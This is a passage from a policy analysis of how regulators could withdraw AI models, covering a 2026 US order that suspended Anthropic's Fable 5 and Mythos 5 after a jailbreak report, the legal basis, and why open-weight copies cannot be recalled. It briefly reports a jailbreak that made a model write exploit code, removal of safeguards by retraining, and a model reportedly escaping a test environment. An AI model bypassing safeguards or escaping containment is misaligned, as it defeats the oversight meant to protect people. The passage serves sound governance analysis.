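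The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate restrictions on the right to property in the public interest. Such restrictions do not always require compensation. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that Britain could order the destruction of fish to control a disease without paying the farmers.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows where the cost can arise. The government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed the decision after Fukushima in 2011. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the state could close the plants but owed the owners some compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the extension and for some electricity they had lost the right to produce. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. An AI regulator that extended a grace period because it was behind on reviews, and then cut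 the extension short, could face the same kind of claim.

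## Withdrawing a model that its developer still controls

If a hosted model fails its review, or its developer never submits a safety case, the developer must withdraw it. This is technically easy for Model A because its customers have never had the weights. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. It is harder to decide what evidence justifies a withdrawal and what customers should use instead.

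### The steps of a withdrawal

The developer first makes its own servers refuse requests for the model. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, so the developer must also get each cloud partner to cut access. Other software companies may have built the model into their products and must remove or replace it. A regulator should require the developer to keep a list of these partners and confirm that each has acted, because the order fails if even one keeps serving the model.

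After a developer withdraws a model, software that requests it normally gets an error message, and any task that depends on the model stops. The developer can avoid this by sending the requests to an older model. But customers wrote their instructions and ran their tests with the withdrawn model, so the older one may make mistakes that nobody has checked for. A hospital might prefer an error message to an unannounced switch. Under a default-halt rule, the older model would also need an exemption or an accepted safety case of its own.

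An order to stop serving customers doesn't prevent the developer's staff from using the model. A regulator that thought the model too dangerous for customers would probably want to restrict staff use too, but some engineers would need access to find and fix the fault.

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so its withdrawals are reversible. Deletion is permanent and works only if the developer finds every copy. Encrypted storage, as with OpenAI's prototype, seems better for most failed models because they may be able to return with stronger safeguards.

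A withdrawal order should also suspend the deletion of logs, since they may show whether anyone exploited the fault. Anthropic deletes customers' prompts to Fable 5 and the model's answers after 30 days, according to GitHub (2026), which offers the model in its Copilot coding assistant.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

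The table combines Axios's account with the companies' own notices.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily |
| 1:00 pm | They give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written order from the Commerce Department |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces that it has suspended both models |
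| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that it is revoking access for all users in all regions |
| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 11:04 pm | Notion, a maker of workplace software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |

Accounts of the 90-minute notice period differ. The Decoder, summarising Axios, wrote that it began with the written order. Axios got the figure from a source at Anthropic, who said it was given in the 1 pm call. Anthropic says the written order took effect immediately, so the company had about four hours' informal warning of a takedown but no formal notice.

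Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. The order did not require Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A regulator that wants the option of a partial withdrawal should therefore make developers set up identity checks beforehand.

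Customers switched to older models fairly smoothly. GitHub kept older Claude models available, and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records that Notion switched customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. This was possible because the order covered only the two newest models. If a default halt took all of a company's models offline on the same day, its customers would have no older model to use.

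### The reason given and Anthropic's objection

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Freifeld reported for Reuters that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Both outlets had seen the letter, and both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named a type of risk without explaining why these two models posed it. This reading also fits Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company says it received no specific details of the concern and infers that the cause was a "jailbreak", a method of bypassing a model's safeguards.

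Giving the administration's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic gives a much milder account, saying Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight succeeded. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings.

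Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show the report to Moussouris. But the government has published no technical evidence for its more serious view, so Anthropic's account is better supported.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier. The company objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law, and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

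### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the department had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

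He considers the authority plausible, but it depends on treating access to a model as an export. A foreign employee who handles the weights receives the technology itself, while a customer only sends questions and gets answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that "potential access" to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules don't treat sharing finished software as releasing its source code merely because someone might reconstruct the code from it.

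In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

The order also lacked a published standard. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, whether he had judged other models the same way and what would persuade him to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

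A default-halt law would avoid most of these problems by giving the regulator explicit power over access to hosted models. The developer would also know in advance what it had to show. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. But nobody had accepted or rejected a safety case, so there was no agreed list of assumptions to check Amazon's finding against.

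### How the models came back

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

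Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost 19 days offline. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* describes an earlier return with nationality checks, but Anthropic's timeline rules that out.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

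Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give it early access to major new models and their safeguards for testing
- to report significant jailbreaks quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

It is unclear how far these commitments were conditions of the models' return. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. In a statement four days later, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred only to an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Under a default halt, promises like these would belong in the safety case, and the regulator could suspend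 the model again if the developer broke them.

### Would the same standard halt all new models?

Anthropic claimed that if the government applied its standard across the industry, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." The government never stated its standard, so the claim has to be tested against different possible standards.

If a single narrow jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model, Anthropic is right that the standard would rule out new models. It says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind, and nobody is known to have built a model that resists them all. Anthropic may even understate the effect, because the standard would also remove models already in use, including the eight that reproduced the exploit.

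However, an administration official told Axios that a jailbreak matters only in a model at least as capable as Mythos, and that other models had not reached that level. This narrower standard would have left most deployments alone but put every later frontier model under review. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so officials were not focused only on Anthropic.

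Later events also count against a general halt. Fable 5 returned with a filter that still sometimes fails, and GitHub says a successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available in Copilot by 1 September. Whatever standard the government eventually used, a developer could meet it in under three weeks. The claim therefore holds for a rule that demands perfect resistance to jailbreaks, but not for what the government did.

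A default-halt regulator would have to say how serious a jailbreak must be before an accepted safety case fails. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to discover. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak of a new model scores lower if older models are just as dangerous. This is reasonable for deciding whether to single out one model, but a regulator reviewing all existing models would also have to ask whether the older ones should remain available.

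### What users lose

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It depends on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a litigant, Legion had reason to emphasize the harm, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Losing a model it had used for two years would probably have been much more disruptive.

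The withdrawal also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and some may have been among the people best able to fix the fault. A suspension order should normally exempt approved testers and the engineers repairing the safeguards.

Ordinary users can become attached to a model even when a better one is available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users who relied on GPT-4o for companionship or creative work protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounted to several hundred thousand people.

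Withdrawing GPT-4o hurts users who are attached to it, but their attachment is weak evidence about whether the model is safe. An OpenAI update had once made GPT-4o flatter users too much, and flattery may be part of what some of them missed. A regulator should give such users time and support without treating their protests as evidence for the safety case.

Companies usually limit these costs by giving notice. On 31 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, about six months after announcing the retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* still lists costs to users who value particular models and to researchers who study them.

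### What companies promise to do

A default halt would matter less if companies reliably withdrew models that fell short of their own safety standards. Anthropic once promised something close to this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Under the October 2024 version, the last resort for a model already in service was to replace it with a less capable one until the protections were ready.

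Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include making a strong argument that dangerous models are safe. The company reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing appropriate.

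Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify them. These reports could supply much of the material for a retroactive safety case. But Anthropic makes the final judgement itself, and in June it judged that Fable 5 should stay available although the government disagreed.

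Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competitive pressure is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises, but it also supports a binding rule, because a developer would lose less by withdrawing a model if its rivals had to meet the same standard.

### Immediate or phased withdrawal

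The choice between suspending a model at once and phasing it out depends on how much harm the model might do during the notice period. Suppose that withdrawing a model overnight would cost its customers $200 million more than withdrawing it over 30 days. If an accident would cause $1 billion of damage, immediate suspension is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident during those 30 days by more than 20 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold falls to 0.2 points. A regulator therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify an overnight suspension when the possible harm is moderate than when it is extreme.

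The calculation should count only the risk that suspension removes. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have got the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online, so suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce the risk from the technique Amazon had found. Suspension would have reduced the risk more if the technique had given attackers access to abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had.

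Phased withdrawal also creates risks, because malicious users would know how long they have left once the developer announces an end date, and competitors could collect the model's answers for distillation before then. The developer could reduce both risks by closing the model to new customers immediately, limiting remaining customers' use and switching off the most dangerous functions first. Hospitals and similar users could keep access longest. The two-stage return of Mythos 5 suggests that a developer can manage different levels of access if it knows who its customers are.

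TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a July bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. A default-halt regulator would need the power to act earlier, on evidence that a safety case had failed.

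That power should have a time limit. An emergency suspension might lapse after 14 days unless the regulator had given the developer its evidence and stated the conditions for restoring access. If the developer had only missed a deadline or made a weak case, a notice period of one to three months would be more proportionate. The regulator should also stagger deadlines for models that customers use as substitutes, so that users of the first to go offline can switch to another.

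## Copies of open-weight models already in circulation

Users of Fable 5 lost access within hours because its weights had never left servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. No order could cut off access to Model D, the open-weight model, in the same way, because people worldwide have already downloaded it and can run it without the developer's help or even an internet connection. A government can still act against companies that distribute D, host it or sell products built on it. Such an order could make D harder to find and less widely used, though people disagree about how much that would achieve.

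### Why publication cannot be undone

The weights are an ordinary file and are easy to copy. If D has 120 billion weights, as OpenAI's comparable gpt-oss-120B does, and stores each in four bits, the file takes up 60 gigabytes (GB) and fits on a memory stick. Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1,560 GB, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). Downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Whoever downloads it can then copy it to other machines, and nobody else has a record of those copies.

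*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares gpt-oss-120B with GPT-4o, which flattered its users after an update. OpenAI could reverse that update for everyone because it ran the servers. If testers found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but it would have no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

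Besides running D without filters, a private owner can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough of this training, so protective techniques can only make removing them harder. People have already published thousands of text models altered in this way.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that owners can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it for an ordinary purpose, and standard tests may not reveal the change. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach and act on it. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work that their licence prohibited.

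### How far the models have spread

Fortune (2026) reported in August that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in about six months. Alibaba said it had released more than 460 models and that others had made over 300,000 modified versions. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now hosts more than three million public models, according to *Open source*, a news listing on AIAIAI.FYI.

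These totals greatly overstate how many people have a dangerous model. Three billion downloads in six months is about 16 million a day, and many of those presumably come from automated systems fetching the same file again. Most downloads are also of very small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own figures, puts models with under a billion weights at 83% of all downloads to date.

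Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B had over 3 million downloads a month, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* shows about 410,000 downloads of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 within a month of its release in September 2026. Even if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, a regulator would have to find about 410 copies of GLM-5.3 from that first month, and over 3,000 new copies of gpt-oss-120B every month.

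Derivatives make the job even harder. The ten review teams in the earlier example would need 7,500 years to review 300,000 of them. Most are probably minor variations on weak models, so a regulator would need a quick way to identify the few that matter.

### What it takes to run them

D's 60 GB of weights would fit on a single AI chip with 80 GB of memory. Larger models need more memory, but a wealthy individual or a small company could run some of them. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and nextbigwhat's *Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes it as optimised for Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

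Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs much more hardware. AMD ran it on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) warns that eight chips with 192 GB each are not enough in practice, because they leave no room for the model's working memory. It also says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers.

A private user doesn't need to serve customers and can run a compressed version. Unsloth publishes several for K3, and the smallest needs about 540 GB of memory, according to Build Fast with AI, which is not always reliable on hardware. The figure is plausible because it works out to about 1.5 bits per weight. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate.

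Hardware costs limit who can run the strongest open models, but they offer little protection against D. The limit weakens each year as chips and model compression improve.

### Points of control

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of a default halt. Suppose a regulator decides that D is too dangerous to remain in use. The table shows what the regulator could achieve with an order to each group that handles D.

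| Who receives the order | What it would stop | What would remain | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's developer | Official downloads, the developer's own service and its further training of D | All copies held by others | Supervision of one known company |
| Download sites | Easy access to D and its known derivatives | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and disguised versions | A list of banned files and a way to recognise altered ones |
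| Cloud hosts | Ready-made access to D on the host's servers | Customers who load their own copies onto rented machines | Customer checks and some power to inspect |
| Commercial services | Open sale of products built on D | Products that conceal which model they use | Disclosure rules, audits and fines |
| Owners of large chip clusters | Use of D on a large scale, and heavy retraining | Use and light retraining on small machines | A register of chips and regular inspections |
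| Holders of private copies | Use by people who obey the law | Secret use offline | Searches of homes, offices and computers |

D's developer is the easiest to supervise but has little left to switch off. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop inference and shut a system down completely, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. Those controls would only affect copies of D on the developer's own servers. The bill might not cover D at all, because it would initially apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Training D at 40% of full speed would take about 3.5 million H100 hours, or roughly $10 million at $3 an hour. The order should also let the developer keep publishing safety patches for D, since responsible owners would install them.

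Download sites can use a digital fingerprint to block exact copies of D, but not altered ones. Casper and colleagues describe reliably tracing a model's origins as an unsolved problem. But The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories receive 99.2% of its downloads, so a site could stop most downloads of D and its derivatives by checking its popular files first.

A US order directed at download sites could also fail in court. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) suggests that a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. She notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on open models applies to the government's own purchases.

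Cloud companies can easily stop advertising D, but they don't normally check what customers run on rented machines. Regulators could require them to verify the identity of anyone renting a large number of chips. Sharma reports that the Trump administration has considered making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would give them a strong reason to check what customers run. A developer may also know who its largest hosts are. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it, so a regulator could ask Moonshot for a list of them. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary opposed to export controls on AI, accepts that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

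Businesses that build products on D would need time to replace it. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, but removing technology that customers depend on can take much longer. After six years, the United States is still removing Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for that work, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Software is easier to replace than radio masts, and Sharma suggests that a government ministry could move from a Chinese model to an American one within about three months. That would be a reasonable notice period for most users of D.

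Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Their draft agreement would give countries 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips.

That limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have a total of 1,280 GB. Any machine that can hold the full version of Kimi K3 on its AI chips would therefore have to be in a monitored facility. The compressed version and D would fit on unmonitored hardware. But the agreement lets people run existing models even in monitored facilities, so inspectors would learn where the full K3 might be running but would have no power to stop it.

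Governments could enforce an order against private copies only through very intrusive searches. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers if those computers became able to train dangerous models, and they say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. The same objections apply to searching for people who run D at home.

### Would a ban on hosting work?

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would cap further training of open models but not restrict their use, because they think governments can feasibly prevent only large modifications. Heavy retraining takes many chips for a long time, but a single machine can run a model in a short time.

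In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a Tech Policy Press article, MacCarthy (2026) is more optimistic about stopping use. He opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. People get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models underground and that ordinary companies would no longer want them. He compares this to bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He sees the main obstacle as the difficulty of applying US law to foreign companies and data centres.

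The ban would not stop a determined private user who already has a copy of D from using it in an attack. A user without a copy would need to find only one foreign site or acquaintance willing to share a 60 GB file. The ban could deter less skilled or committed people, and an unofficial copy might contain malicious changes. But MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak here, because a smuggler who sells a gun no longer has it, while someone who shares D still has D. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, even though making it is a serious crime in many countries.

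Scher and colleagues' cap would not stop this user either. It would prevent the large modifications needed to make D much more capable, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power, and MacCarthy himself says it can take minutes. He describes an altered Chinese model that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic, though he doesn't say whether the answer would have worked.

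By contrast, an ordinary company that uses D, such as a hospital, has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, so it would almost certainly stop if the law required it to. MacCarthy is right here, and the claim that governments can't prevent use is too broad. This matters most for accidents, which become more likely as more companies give models access to their systems. According to cybersecurity researchers MacCarthy cites, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Withdrawing a model like that from thousands of companies would remove most of the opportunities for an accident.

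For deliberate attacks, the benefit of a ban depends on who it stops. Suppose 100 people a year would try to cause a catastrophe with D, with an average chance of success of one in 1,000. The yearly risk is about 9.5%. If a ban stops 90 of them and all 100 are equally capable, the risk falls to about 1%. But if the ten who persist are the most skilled and account for 80% of the original risk, it only falls to about 8%. The second case seems more realistic, because skilled and determined people are better able to get around a ban.

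MacCarthy himself identifies foreign hosts as a problem. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral published the model on Hugging Face in October 2026. If the US government banned the model, it could order Hugging Face to remove the file but could not easily stop Mistral from offering it on servers in France. It could penalise a foreign host that had American customers or used American banks, but a host with neither would have little reason to comply.

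Restrictions can also push users toward foreign models. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, grew after the US government limited access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in the summer of 2026.

MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers, with access to the American market as an incentive. China may have its own reasons to agree, since Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. Such controls would affect future releases but would not recall models already public. If the two governments also agreed to act against existing models, they could remove D from the largest commercial hosts in both countries, which neither could do alone.

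The two positions conflict less than they appear to because they have different goals. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so a few secret copies of D matter little as long as nobody can greatly improve the copies. MacCarthy wants to reduce the everyday risks of models that people already use, which a ban would do if most companies obeyed it. Neither position offers a way to stop a capable attacker who already has a copy.

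A ban would also hurt security teams, which use open models to find and fix faults in their own systems and would obey the ban while attackers would not. This is a good reason not to ban most existing open models. A default-halt law could issue orders to hosts and download sites only for the few models whose ordinary use is dangerous, or which give unskilled people abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

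### The NTIA's plan to monitor open models

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, examined powerful models with widely available weights and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It did not rule out future restrictions. Its *Recommendations* set out a plan to collect evidence about the models, evaluate it against thresholds chosen in advance, and act when the risks clearly outweighed the benefits.

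For each risk, the government would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. Closed models would provide much of the warning, since open models tend to gain the same abilities later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway". By December 2026 that runway was short, with the leading open model 93 days behind the frontier according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

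The possible responses included licensing models before release, allowing only hosted access, and ordering platforms to remove restricted weights. But the NTIA warned that it may be impossible to eliminate an ability once an open model has it, so restrictions work best before release. Its plan was therefore much better suited to preventing another Model D than to dealing with the existing one. It also acknowledged that the government lacked the staff and expertise to monitor many of the risks.

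The plan lost much of its support within months, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the basis for the Biden administration's work on AI safety, in January 2025. Federal policy on testing later became stricter for closed models but not for open ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House told AI companies in August 2026 that its voluntary review of advanced models would exempt open ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply, though people might have been downloading it for months by then.

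MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Officials also discussed banning open models that summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). So the United States still has no general procedure for deciding whether an open model already in circulation is too dangerous, and no agency clearly responsible for tracking such models.

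### A safety case without an operator

A default-halt rule relies on somebody who can make a safety case and must stop if the regulator rejects it. Some copies of D have such an operator. A cloud company that hosts D controls its own filters and can see how customers use the model, so it can file a case for that service much as the developer of Model A would. A hospital can do the same for a copy on its own computers. To avoid thousands of nearly identical cases, the regulator could publish a standard one for common low-risk uses and let each organisation confirm that it meets the conditions.

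Nobody can do this for all the other copies. The original developer knows how it trained D but not who has it, what they have changed or which tools they have connected. Download sites know even less about how people use it. The developer also has little reason to write a convincing case, because copies of D will keep running whatever the regulator decides, whereas it would lose its income from Model A if that model's case failed. A law could still require the developer to hand over its test results and training records, and fine it for refusing.

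A government institute could then write an assessment of D and have a separate body review it, so that the same officials don't both make the argument and accept it. The strongest argument would be that D can't give material help with a catastrophe even without its safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards and train D for harmful tasks, as a skilled attacker would, then measure what it could do. Casper and colleagues list better tests of this kind among the field's unsolved problems. The argument might hold for a fairly weak model, but the institute would have to repeat the tests as new tools and training methods appeared.

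If D can give material help, the assessment could only rest on the claim that society's defences would probably stop an attacker who has an unrestricted copy of D. The NTIA pointed out that the best way to reduce a risk is often to act outside the model, for example by restricting the physical materials an attacker would need or making likely targets more resilient. Özcan and colleagues also want governments to invest in this kind of preparedness.

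Such a claim needs evidence about the defences themselves. Suppose D can help people attack a newly discovered fault in 100,000 servers, and the owners repair half of the remaining faulty servers each week. After one week, 50,000 are still exposed, and after four weeks, 6,250 are. The assessment would have to show that attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe through these servers while they remained exposed. It would also need to identify which of them were used by hospitals or power stations, because the overall repair rate doesn't show whether the most important targets are still exposed.

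Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough in general, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and because attackers may have a dangerous head start even where defenders eventually gain the advantage. Their argument is mainly about AI far more capable than D, so it does not rule out a defence-based assessment for an older model. But it suggests that such an assessment would be more convincing for cyberattacks, where owners can repair their systems, than for a pandemic.

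Defences also belong to many organisations. The institute can't promise that every company will repair its servers, and good defences in one country may not protect people in another. If the defences turn out to be too weak, nobody can switch D off while others improve them.

This last difference means a regulator should not treat the assessment as an accepted safety case. A safety case gives an operator permission to continue, but people with private copies of D can run them without permission. The assessment would help in deciding what else to do, such as ordering hosts to withdraw D, warning the owners of vulnerable systems or paying for repairs. The law could require the government to publish a plan for those steps within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, whenever an assessment found existing defences inadequate.

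## Open-weight releases after the rule takes effect

A regulator can do little about copies of Model D that people already have, but it can stop a developer from publishing the next model like it. Suppose the imaginary developer finishes Model E after the rule begins, using 5×10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as D. It had permission to train E and now wants to publish the weights. Until it does, E is still on the developer's servers, and the developer can test it, delay its release or lock it away. Soon after publication, strangers will have copies, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a halt can affect E.

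*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. A default halt suits open releases well in this respect because it requires the developer to produce its evidence before release. But the developer has to show much more than it would for a hosted model.

### What the safety case must show

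If the developer publishes E's weights, anyone can change the model in any way and run it anywhere, for any purpose. The safety case has to hold for all of those uses, not just for one stated use and setting.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies standard controls that stop working once a model's weights are public, including identity checks on users, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where people deploy the model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3. The table shows how losing these controls affects each part of a safety case.

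| Part of the case | Hosted release of E | Open-weight release of E |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | E gives no serious help with a catastrophe while its filters are on | No version that a well-funded attacker could make from E gives such help |
| Users | The developer can check identities and ban abusers | The case holds if the most capable attackers have E |
| Safeguards | The filters work and the developer will keep them on | The safeguards survive further training, or the case does not rely on them |
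| Monitoring | Staff would notice serious misuse | The case holds if nobody notices misuse |
| Faults | The developer can patch or withdraw E within a stated time | The risk is acceptable with no patch and no withdrawal |
| Duration | The case holds until the next review | The case holds for as long as copies are useful, including with future tools |

The second column is hard to satisfy partly because attackers can share their work. Most people who download E could not remove its safeguards, but a skilled team could do so once and publish the result. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. They don't say how much lower, so a regulator would have to set the margin.

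They also leave out loss of human control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A default-halt regulator should probably include it. Even if publishing E made it no more likely to escape a test environment, the developer could not shut down someone else's copy if it escaped.

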